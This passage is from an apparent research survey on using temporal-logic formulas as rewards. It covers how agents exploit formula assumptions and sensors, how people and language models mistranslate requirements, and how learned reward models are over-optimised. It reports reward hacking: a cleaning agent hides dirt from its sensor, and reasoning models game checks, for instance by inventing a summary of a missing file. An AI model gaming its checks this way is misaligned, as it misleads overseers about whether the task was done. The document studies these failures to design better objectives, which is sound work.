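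Their other remedy is a cost function that favours quick visits. They apply it only to policies that already have the highest satisfaction probability, so saving time can't lead the agent to abandon the task. Subtracting a time penalty from a robustness score doesn't prevent this. If the penalty is large enough, the agent scores best by not starting, as with the line robot and its travel penalty.

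In their Pacman experiment, the formula required the agent to collect food and avoid a ghost. After collecting the food, the agent stayed close to the ghost, because every policy that avoided capture was equally good under the formula. A robustness score could help here by rewarding extra distance, at least until another clause had the smallest margin.

### Breaking the environment's assumptions

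Formulas for robots often include assumptions about other people or machines, such as "if the other robot keeps moving, then deliver the parcel". An agent can satisfy such a formula by making the assumption false. The clearest evidence comes from reactive synthesis, in which software constructs a controller from assumptions and guarantees instead of training it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a minimal example in which the specification assumes that the controller's own output will eventually go high. The controller can satisfy this specification by keeping the output low forever, whatever else the specification requires.

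*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells. The specification requires the robot to keep visiting two opposite corners, but only if the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. Standard synthesis software produced a robot that moves into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there. The obstacle can then no longer visit both of its corners, so the specification no longer requires the robot to visit its own.

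The same thing happened with a physical robot in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016). The engineers assumed that a forklift driving forward would eventually leave its station, and that its station sensor wouldn't change while it stood still. The controller sometimes drove forward briefly and then stopped permanently. The forklift could then never leave the station, which broke the first assumption and ended the controller's obligations.

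In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found a subtler case in a simulated delivery robot. Its specification assumed that a movement the robot had requested but not completed would eventually succeed. The controller stopped requesting the movement, so the movement could never succeed. The robot then repeated its "place item" action forever without completing the delivery.

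A graded score can make blocking more attractive. Under the formula "if the other robot eventually comes within 0.5 metres of its dock, then eventually come within 0.5 metres of the delivery point", delivering the parcel scores at most 0.5, but keeping the other robot at least 4 metres from its dock scores at least 3.5. This is inferred from the scoring rule, since the synthesised controllers had yes/no objectives.

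Majumdar and colleagues address this problem with an algorithm that accepts only controllers that always leave the environment some way to meet its assumptions. In mazes where the robot could block the obstacle, standard synthesis always returned a blocking controller. The new algorithm never did, but it was about ten times slower. For a maze with three columns and 20 rows, it took 201 seconds instead of 21, and its controller had 5,799 states instead of 64.

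The algorithm only guarantees that some route to the obstacle's goals stays open. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the obstacle may be unable to take that route, for instance if it first has to return to a charger that the robot is blocking. They also show that no requirement on individual runs can express the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns what the environment could still have done. A robustness score is computed from one run at a time, so it can't express the guarantee either.

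A simpler solution is to choose assumptions that the agent can't break. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, standard synthesis produced controllers that did not block the obstacle. Conner and colleagues removed the assumption that requested actions would eventually succeed and allowed repeated failures in the specification. When the controller also kept no memory of unfinished actions, this produced usable controllers in all six comparisons.

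Conner and colleagues also check for the problem with two programs. Before synthesis, one tests whether a specification lets the controller break its assumptions. After synthesis, the other searches the controller for loops from which it can never reach the goal, and it found the delivery robot's endless placing. A controller that passes this second check may still fail by staying forever in a loop that it could leave. The quadcopter's specification also counts ending in a programmed failure state as reaching the goal, so a pass doesn't mean that the drone can complete its mission.

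A designer training an agent in a simulator could build the assumption into the environment instead of the reward. Blocking the other robot would then add no reward by itself. But if blocking sped up the delivery, the designer would still need a clause to protect the other robot.

### Gaming the measurement

An agent can also exploit the measurements a formula relies on. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning agent on readings from a dirt sensor. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor read clean either way. The trained agent hid two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei did not use a temporal-logic formula, but "eventually no cell reads as dirty" would have the same weakness.

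The remedy was a penalty for covering dirt or for still carrying a piece at the end of a run. The new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the agent's final run still incurred one penalty. Since the agent covered no dirt, it must have ended the run still carrying a piece, which is the other exploit.

The penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement, because half of every training batch came from demonstrations of actual cleaning. In an earlier version that gradually lost these demonstrations, the agent drifted back towards its old behaviour. Osei tested the remedy on a single layout, and it required knowing both exploits in advance.

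Reinforcement learning can also make language models more likely to game checks they encounter after training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where an unwanted action earns a high score. In one, a file describing a required task is empty, and the checker tests only the answer's format. Some models invented a summary of the missing article.

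In all four pairs of openly available models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the trained model exploited the checks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability explains part of this, because before the training some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

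None of these settings uses temporal logic, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would exploit a formula. These models' training data included maths and coding problems with automatically checked answers, and the exploits may have carried over from those problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had learned specific tricks during training or a more general style of reasoning.

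They also tested two remedies on leading models of the time, one of which was to let a model skip an impossible task. This cut the exploit rate in the missing-file setting to below 3% for all models except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well in the coding settings. If "or report that the task is impossible" were added to an STL formula, the report should count only if an independent check confirms it. An "or" formula takes the higher of its two parts' scores, so without the check the agent could score well by reporting every difficult task as impossible.

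The other remedy was to tell the models explicitly not to use the exploit. This brought the rate of exploitation close to zero in a setting where models could log invalid sales to reach a quota, but made less difference in coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect weaker results in real use, because nobody can list every exploit beforehand.

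## Studies of people and translators: errors in the formulas

In the experiments so far, people have been poor at noticing when a formula allows more than its author intended. Supporters of formulas often argue that people can read them and so find mistakes before training starts. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, for example, list interpretability among the advantages of STL. Many of the failures in the previous section began with this kind of mistake, so an objective that people could check by reading would help.

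### Reading formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to check formulas for a game of capture the flag. The blue team had to pick up a flag on a grid and carry it home without running into stationary red agents. Each question showed a starting position and a formula. Participants could answer that the formula was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game for blue, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue loses. This question is relevant to training because an agent may settle on any behaviour that the formula allows.

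On average, participants answered 45% of their 30 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Many participants leaned towards that answer. Their judgments were mostly right for valid formulas but mostly wrong for formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For a designer, approving a bad formula is the more dangerous mistake, because it gives the agent no incentive to avoid the losing plans.

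The participants saw formulas as raw STL, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their errors. Longer or more deeply nested formulas weren't significantly harder either, though all the formulas were short (17 to 49 symbols).

People who knew formal methods tended to do better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most experienced participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful as a warning.

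For this task, participants had to understand the formula and then imagine every plan it permits, which might be just as hard with rules in plain English. The low score is good evidence that people struggle to predict what a formula allows, but weaker evidence that they misread its operators. The participants were also new to the game, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that the percentage would apply to engineers checking real robots.

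Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to raise accuracy with active learning, a standard teaching method in which people practise a skill instead of only reading about it. One group had no active learning, one had it, and one had it with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That is higher than 45%, but active learning doesn't appear to be the reason, since the three groups did not differ significantly.

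Siu and colleagues also checked how researchers support the claim that formulas are interpretable. They searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that used words such as "interpretable" and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited social science research to support it. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the formulas.

All the earlier experiments that Siu and colleagues found involved people with some training. In one, students in a specification class correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in Z, another formal language. They did less well on logical implications (79%) and incomplete operations (63%).

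### Writing formulas

Writing a formula appears to be harder than reading one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, had noticed it.

Over two years, Greenman and colleagues tested 158 students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether sequences of states satisfied a formula. Most errors came from translating English into formulas, which is what a designer does when setting an objective. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. In the final round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate careless slips from misunderstandings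 of the logic.

Some participants left out "always" or "eventually", or added one that didn't belong. A missing "always" would be a serious error in a reward. Without it, "at least 2 metres from the wall" applies only to the first moment of the run, so the robot's starting position determines the score and its later actions have no effect.

People also often misread "until". Prasad, Greenman and colleagues give the example "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" in *Eventually, Understanding*. Many people take this to mean that the motor goes off on arrival. The formula "motor on until at the destination" requires the motor to stay on only until arrival, so leaving it running afterwards doesn't lower the agent's score.

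Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about particular sequences. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag study, but they also had more trouble recognising violations than runs that satisfied the formula. They chose between two answers instead of three, and all had studied LTL, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

STL adds thresholds and deadlines, which are further places to go wrong. Dokhanchi and colleagues had built a graphical tool for drawing requirements, and a few of its users had drawn incorrect ones. To find out whether the tool was to blame, they asked people who already knew temporal logic to write formulas for English sentences. One sentence required a vehicle's speed v to go above 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote:

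eventually{0–30} (if v > 100, then always{0–20} v > 100)

Every possible run satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any time in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the conditional holds. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so the conditional holds at the start. The participant should have used "and" instead of "if … then".

An agent could learn almost nothing from this formula. If the car starts from rest, its speed is 100 below the threshold, so the conditional scores 100 at the first moment. "Eventually" takes the highest score over all moments, so every run scores exactly 100 unless the car stays above 200 for 20 seconds. From the start of training, every episode would be logged as satisfying the formula, even if the car never moved.

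### Slips in published papers

Two of the misprinted scoring rules from the opening section appear next to a correct yes/no definition of the same operator. For example, the swapped "until" rule of Jagabathula and colleagues gives the line robot a score of −3 on "x ≤ 4 until{0–5} x ≥ 3" when its positions are 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4 and 3. The robot satisfies this formula, and its correct score is 0.5.

Bozkurt and colleagues define "or" through "and" and "not", so their misprinted "and" also turns "or" into a minimum, swapping the two operators. Their yes/no rule for "φ until ψ" also mistakenly checks φ twice and never checks ψ. Since "eventually" and "always" are both built from "until", "eventually ψ" would then be true and "always ψ" false whenever the time window contained at least one step.

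Another error makes the task formula impossible to satisfy as printed. In the text, the agent must return to the centre, between −2 and 2, but the printed clause requires x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2 at the same time. No position satisfies both, and the clause's best possible score is −2, at x = 0. Visiting a target triggers this clause, and the full formula requires the agent to visit one.

Nothing suggests that these misprints affected the experiments. Bozkurt and colleagues' agents satisfied the full formula in nearly all runs, so the code must have used the intended clause. Jagabathula and colleagues' tube reward doesn't use the misprinted score. The misprints show that even specialists can overlook a formula that contradicts the sentence next to it, though there are too few to establish an error rate.

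### Automatic translation

A designer could also write the requirement in English and have a language model translate it into a formula. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, trained LLaMA 3-8B to do this. On the STL-DivEn dataset, 68.4% of its formulas matched the reference exactly, compared with 49.6% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. On the older DeepSTL dataset, the figures were 59.9% and 28.5%. This method of producing formulas itself depended on learned rewards, because the training used a sum of four reward models' scores with weights set by hand.

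The fine-tuned model wrote "eventually" instead of "always" when translating a sentence that required a signal to remain below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later. If the signal is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 at those three times, the correct clause scores −0.2 and the mistranslated one scores +0.1. An agent could then satisfy the formula with a single brief dip below 0.3. Another sentence required a car to brake if its rear radar detected an obstacle while it was in reverse. The model left out the reverse-gear condition, so the car would also have to brake for an obstacle behind it when driving forwards.

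RESTL made fewer of these mistakes. In a sample of 100 formulas, Fang and colleagues still counted 15 errors in operators, 18 in numbers and 6 in predicates.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, raised accuracy on DeepSTL to 81.4% with a small specialised model, compared with 66.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51.5% for GPT-5.4. They also built a harder test, STL-Bench, in which most requirements need a calculation, such as converting "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. For 100 of the English requirements, people also judged whether each formula had the right meaning, even if it didn't match the reference.

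| Translator | Matches the reference | Right meaning, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |

Exact matching missed about half of the correct formulas from Claude Opus 4.7. Under exact matching, the specialised model also scored far higher than its competitors, although people found little difference between them. Each of the three models got nearly half of the requirements wrong.

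General models did much better in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), which tested them on 500 requirements written by experts. The strongest models translated about 89% correctly at the first attempt, and a newer generation of models did no better. Ye and Yin argue that accuracy stopped improving partly because people leave out thresholds, deadlines and triggers, which even a better translator can't recover.

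The most recent models in these tests translated into LTL, which has no numerical thresholds. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) compared two large models with their own small translator, which runs on a robot's onboard computer. They used software to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference.

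| Translator | Robot instructions | Nested formulas of unfamiliar shape | Commands to a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small onboard translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The nested formulas come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's tests of earlier models, accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested and as the English input became longer.

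Short sentences can also be hard to translate. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) uses the requirement that only the person who starts a call may talk, while the others may only listen. The models often wrote a formula that covered the speaker but not the listeners, or the reverse.

A translator that usually gets a single requirement right can still often fail on a task with several. If it gets each requirement right 89% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all the requirements of a five-requirement task right only 56% of the time. At 98% per requirement, this rises to 90%.

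These tests also check less than training requires. They count a formula as correct if it gives the right yes/no verdicts, but formulas with the same verdicts can have different robustness scores. For example, writing an altitude clause in feet instead of metres multiplies its margins by about 3.3. This changes the clause's weight relative to the others, and a designer who accepts the translation may not realise that the translator has set that weight.

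### Catching errors before training

Some errors can be detected from the formula alone, without knowing what the designer meant or auditing a trained agent. The debugger by Dokhanchi and colleagues checks for formulas that are always true or never true, clauses that other clauses already imply, and parts that don't affect whether the formula is true. It handles formulas built with "always" and "eventually", but not "until".

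The debugger would flag the speed formula that every run satisfies. It could also flag the impossible return to the centre, but only because it accounts for how predicates relate to one another. A simpler checker might replace "x ≥ 2" with a proposition A and "x ≤ −2" with a proposition B. It would then miss the contradiction, because A and B can both be true when treated as unrelated propositions. Dokhanchi and colleagues avoid this by first dividing overlapping predicates into mutually exclusive ranges.

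A translated formula can be grammatical, satisfiable and not trivially true, yet still have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of all outputs passed software checks for these three properties, but only 27.8% of all outputs were equivalent to the intended formula. At least 58% of the outputs were therefore wrong despite passing every check.

Finding the remaining errors requires information from the designer. In Ye and Yin's method, software translates each formula back into English so that the user can accept it or explain what is wrong. In one of their examples, a blind had to stay closed for five minutes. The first formula used "eventually", and the English version showed that closing the blind for an instant would satisfy the formula. The user objected, and the next formula used "always".

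With this feedback, the accuracy of strong models rose from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 17.6% to 48.0%, but the smallest model gained only one point because it couldn't use the corrections. Most of the improvement disappeared when the models were only told to try again, so the content of the feedback mattered. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with users, had experts audit the accepted formulas, and concluded that the method is reliable.

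The users had different tasks, which may explain the apparent conflict with the capture-the-flag study, where English text didn't help. Ye and Yin's users compare a restated requirement with what they had in mind, while Siu's participants had to work out whether a requirement was strong enough to guarantee a win. Translating a formula back into English can reveal that it doesn't match the designer's sentence, but is much less likely to reveal that the sentence itself permits a bad plan. Users may also approve too readily, as Siu's participants did.

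Example trajectories can make such gaps easier to see. Siu and colleagues recommend showing them next to the formula and having people choose between several formulas instead of approving a single one. Prasad and colleagues combine these ideas in a method called PICK. A language model proposes several formulas, and the software adds variants that reflect common misconceptions. It then finds sequences of states that satisfy one candidate but not another and asks the user whether each sequence is acceptable.

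One of their examples is the requirement that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. The incorrect candidate "red now, and eventually never red again" accepts a light that is on for the first three states and rejects one that is on only in the second. A user can judge both sequences without knowing any logic. In a study with people who knew essentially no LTL, the median participant classified 8 sequences when there were 3 candidates and 13 when there were 9.

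PICK can select only from its candidate formulas, though it can report that none of them fits. If every candidate contains the same mistake, they won't differ on it, and the user may never see a sequence that exposes it. For STL, the software would also have to choose informative numerical trajectories, such as one that misses a threshold by 0.1.

Designers can also be trained. Prasad and colleagues offer a free online tutor that infers a learner's likely misconception from wrong answers and chooses the next questions to address it. This may help with specific errors such as the one about "until". Training may help less with harder skills, since practice and feedback did not significantly improve people's ability to judge whole specifications in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues.

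Designers can also have software learn the formula from labelled runs or from people's preferences instead of writing it themselves. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a teacher labels sequences and answers questions in plain language, and the software infers a formula in a version of LTL for finite sequences. The paper leaves a study with human users and unreliable labels to future work.

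Learned formulas still need checking, and they can be hard to read. Siu and colleagues quote one from a paper on learning temporal properties from data, with conditions such as "z is below 1.69 throughout steps 470 to 491". The formula is short and precise, but a reader would struggle to say what behaviour it describes or whether 1.69 matters. A person who can't write a correct formula may also be unable to tell whether a learned one is correct.

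### The comparison with hand-shaped rewards

People's 45% accuracy in checking STL formulas would be a reason to prefer hand-shaped rewards only if people could check those rewards more accurately. Neither of the two STL validation studies tested whether they can, so the question is still open.

The capture-the-flag game would suit such a test. Some participants would see a formula and others a reward function, such as 10 points for bringing the flag home, −5 for touching a red agent and −0.1 for each step. Both groups would predict whether a well-trained agent would win safely. Without discounting, a shortcut that involves touching a red agent once increases the total reward if it saves more than 50 steps. To notice that, a participant would have to compare the weights and study the map, which may well be harder than reading a formula.

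The group with the formula would also face a new difficulty, because an agent trained on a robustness score doesn't treat all satisfying runs alike. The studies of reading and writing asked people about a formula's yes/no meaning, not its score. Someone who correctly reads "eventually x ≥ 3, and always x ≤ 6" may not expect the line robot to continue past 3 to 4.5.

Formulas have better checking tools than rewards. A program can flag a formula that is unsatisfiable or always true, but a weighted sum of terms can't have either error. Example trajectories could help with rewards too. Software could find two runs that two sets of weights rank differently and ask the designer which is better.

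## Comparative studies: formulas and learned reward models

Someone who can't write a correct formula may still know how to perform the task or pick the better of two runs. Learned reward models rely on these demonstrations or choices instead of a written requirement. Few studies compare these models fairly with formulas, because most studies that involve both give one side extra information or combine the two.

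### Rewards from choices and demonstrations

A reward model usually assumes that people choose between two runs with some randomness, and that a bigger difference in reward makes the choice more predictable. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers run A to run B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R(A) is the reward of run A. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

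Suppose people compare three runs of the line robot, which turn back at 3.5, 4.5 and 2. They prefer 3.5 to 4.5 in three comparisons out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the fitted reward of the first run is higher than that of the second by log 3, or 1.10. They prefer 4.5 to 2 nine times out of ten, so the second run's reward is higher than the third's by log 9, or 2.20. The model then predicts that people would prefer 3.5 to 2 about 96% of the time, although nobody compared those two runs. The fitted reward ranks the first run above the second because these people like short trips. The formula ranks the second run higher, with a robustness score of 1.5 against 0.5 for the first.

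Adding 10 to every reward would leave all of these predictions unchanged. A fitted reward therefore ranks runs but has no equivalent of a robustness score of zero, so it doesn't show which runs are acceptable. The model also assumes that people can rank every pair. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) drops this assumption. It learns preferences over temporal goals and allows some pairs of goals to remain unranked.

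Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. A common version assumes that a demonstrator produces each run with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the run's total reward, so better runs are more likely but mistakes still happen. For example, suppose a worker steering a warehouse robot can take a 10-step route across a wet floor or a 14-step route around it, and goes around in nine demonstrations out of ten. The total reward for going around must then be higher by ln 9, or about 2.20. If each step lowers the reward by 0.1, the four extra steps lower it by 0.4, so crossing the wet floor must lower it by 2.60.

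Other rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well. If the worker was avoiding that particular aisle and didn't mind the water, the 2.60 applies to the aisle rather than the water. An agent trained on a reward that assigns the 2.60 to the aisle would drive across a wet floor anywhere else.

### Formulas that rank demonstrations

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses formulas to make demonstrations more informative. The user writes several formulas and ranks them by priority, and each demonstration's score is a weighted sum of its robustness scores. If a demonstration satisfies every formula, the states on its path receive rewards that rise towards the end. If it violates a safety formula, only the states where the violation occurs receive a penalty, so even a failed demonstration is useful.

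They compared this method with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning on small grids and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) extended the method to simulated robot arms. The table gives the number of demonstrations for each approach.

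| Task | Formulas and demonstrations | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid (2021) | 3 | 70 |
| 7×7 grid (2021) | 5 | 150 |
| FrozenLake, 4×4 (2021) | 4 | 150 |
| FrozenLake, 8×8 (2021) | 5 | 800 |
| Mountain Car (2021) | 2–3 | 10–20 |
| Arm reaches a pose (2023) | 5 | 50 |
| Surgical arm reaches a needle (2023) | 5 | 100 |
| Arm places a cube (2023) | 5 | 16 |
| Arm opens a door (2023) | 5 | 16 |

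The two methods start from different information. On the grids, the formulas specify where the goal is, which cells to avoid and that the agent should hurry, while inverse reinforcement learning has to infer all of this from the demonstrations. The formula-based agent also receives the robustness scores of its safety requirements during training, and each training run ends as soon as it breaks one. The grid results show that a few formulas can replace dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, which is valuable when somebody can write them, but not that robustness scores make better use of the same knowledge. An agent trained on the formulas alone would have been a useful control, since the demonstrations may add very little on these grids.

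The 2021 comparison measured demonstrations and computing time but not safety violations. In 2023, the trained robot arms succeeded in over 99% of tests on the two reaching tasks, 96% on the cube and 100% on the door. But Puranic and colleagues appear to have taken most of the figures for the competing methods from earlier papers. The figure of 16 demonstrations for the cube and the door is the top of a range. The competing method, OPIRL, also opened the door with as few as 4 demonstrations, though its training was less stable.

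The arms needed few demonstrations partly because training soon stopped relying on them. After each training cycle, the method collects new runs from the agent, scores them with the formulas and derives the next reward from the good ones. On three of the four tasks, these runs replace the original demonstrations completely. The original demonstrations came from agents trained on a reward that an expert had shaped by hand, so they depended on the manual reward design that the method is meant to avoid.

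The 2023 method also loses the guarantee that a positive score means the specification is satisfied. It adds up the scores of the separate formulas and subtracts λ times the differences between them, where the designer sets λ from 0 up to 1. With λ at 0.5, a run that scores 1 on one formula and −0.1 on the other gets 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, even though it violates the second formula. A run that scores 0.1 on both satisfies both formulas but gets only 0.2.

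When the target was on the table, one arm pushed the cube there without picking it up, which nobody had asked it to do. This satisfied the formula, which required the cube to end up near its target. Puranic and colleagues count this as acceptable, but an owner who cares about scratches might not, and the formula has no clause about scratches.

In the earlier paper *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022), the priorities also came from the demonstrations. A simulated warehouse robot had to reach a goal among three obstacles. Trained with one learning algorithm, it succeeded in 79 of 100 trials using the learned reward and 81 using an expert's hand-shaped reward. With another algorithm, it succeeded in 90 and 93. Half of the 30 demonstrations had failed, so the robot succeeded much more often than the demonstrations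 it learned from. As with the arms, the demonstrations came from an agent trained on the expert's reward.

The method gives the highest priority to the formula that the demonstrations satisfy by the largest scaled margin. A large margin is a doubtful sign of what a person cares about, because some requirements are easy to satisfy. A driver on an empty road, for example, stays far from other cars without trying. In a study with 146 participants, the learned priorities for driving videos differed from people's own rankings in 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66% for random rankings.

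### Preferences inside a formula

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, came closest to comparing formulas and learned reward models on equal data. They use weighted STL, which multiplies the score of each clause and each moment by a positive weight before taking minima and maxima. An algorithm then searches for weights that reproduce people's choices.

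In the line robot example, the weighted score is min(w₁(m − 3), w₂(6 − m)), where m is the furthest point the robot reaches. Equal weights put the best turning point at 4.5, while w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 1 move it to 3.5, where both terms equal 2.5. Other positive weights can put it anywhere strictly between 3 and 6, so weights learned from preference data can correct the formula's bias toward surplus margin. But positive weights cannot change the sign of a score, so a run that violates the formula never ranks above one that satisfies it.

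Eight people each watched pairs of simulated, legal drives, 50 approaching a stop sign and 50 approaching a pedestrian crossing, and chose the drive they preferred in each pair. Karagulle and colleagues fitted weighted STL, a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to 35 of each 50 pairs and tested them on the other 15. In a further test for one participant, they used each model to choose between a legal and an illegal approach to the stop sign.

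| Test | Weighted STL | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts new choices, stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Predicts new choices, crossing | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Prefers the legal drive, after training on legal drives only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Prefers the legal drive, after training that included 50 legal–illegal pairs | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The models predicted people's preferences about equally well. The large difference is in the third row, where both learned models did worse than chance. The ordinary robustness score was one of their six inputs, but every drive in the training data had satisfied the rule, so the data contained no evidence that a negative score was bad. Fifty examples were enough to fix most of this, though Karagulle and colleagues point out that realistic examples of dangerous driving can be hard to obtain.

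The 100% for weighted STL follows from its definition and would hold for any data. But it applies only to pairs of individual runs, so an agent that maximises the average weighted score can still prefer a gamble, as the fast line robot did. The study didn't train a driving policy on any of the three models, so it can't show how they behave when an agent tries to exploit them.

The guarantee becomes a disadvantage when the formula is wrong. A passenger may prefer a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child, even if the formula forbids crossing it. No weights can represent that preference, but a Bradley-Terry model could learn it from enough examples.

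Adjusting a formula's weights cannot produce every preference ranking, even among runs that all satisfy the formula. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, consider the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four runs with x and y margins of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Weights can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. For example, no weights rank both the first and last runs above the two more balanced ones. If the weight on x is small enough for the first run to beat the second, the last run scores below the second because its x margin is tiny.

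Writing the same formula twice with "or" between the copies makes all 24 rankings possible, because each copy has its own weights. Writing it twice with "and" doesn't help. Both versions mean the same as the original, so a designer can't tell from a formula's meaning which preferences can be learned with it.

The choice of clauses matters too. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replaced random search for the weights with an exact optimisation method. They used it to rank cars in Formula 1 races at Monza, with clauses about laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. After training on three races, the formula correctly ordered 85.3% of pairs in a fourth, counting pairs with cars that didn't finish. Removing the lap-time clause raised accuracy on the training races from 85.3%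 to 90.2% but lowered it on the test race to 64.7%. With non-finishers excluded, the two formulas tied at 81.7%. A single test race is weak evidence, but the drop could not have been predicted from the training accuracy.

None of these studies compares an agent trained on a robustness score with one trained on a neural reward model, with equal human effort for each and an independent measure of success. Without such a test, there isn't enough evidence to say that either approach is better overall.

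### Stronger optimisation

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor objective, because training against it changes the behaviour it has to score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, fitted other reward models to its labels, and optimised a language model against these proxies.

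They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using a statistical distance K between the two models' outputs. The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises, first rose in proportion to √K and then fell. When the system simply picked the best of many sampled answers, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

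d(α − βd), where d = √K.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Optimisation past the peak lowers the gold score, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

A larger reward model delays over-optimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists findings that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, while the size of the language model made little difference across the two sizes tested. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, show the same rise and fall in performance. With these methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

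Newer techniques haven't removed the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Refitting the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews another remedy, which is to fit several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

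Many recent reward models are language models that write out a verdict. According to the survey, better reasoning in such a judge doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes a judge's accuracy on fixed comparisons from the quality of the policy trained on its verdicts. Recent overviews, such as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still rely on the 2022 experiments for the basic rise and fall.

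A version of the line robot example shows where the errors come from. If people prefer longer trips and compare only runs that turn back between 3 and 4.5, the reward R = m fits all their choices. An agent trained on this reward drives past 6 and never turns back, because no run in the data came near the limit. The more thoroughly an agent searches, the further it gets from the runs people judged.

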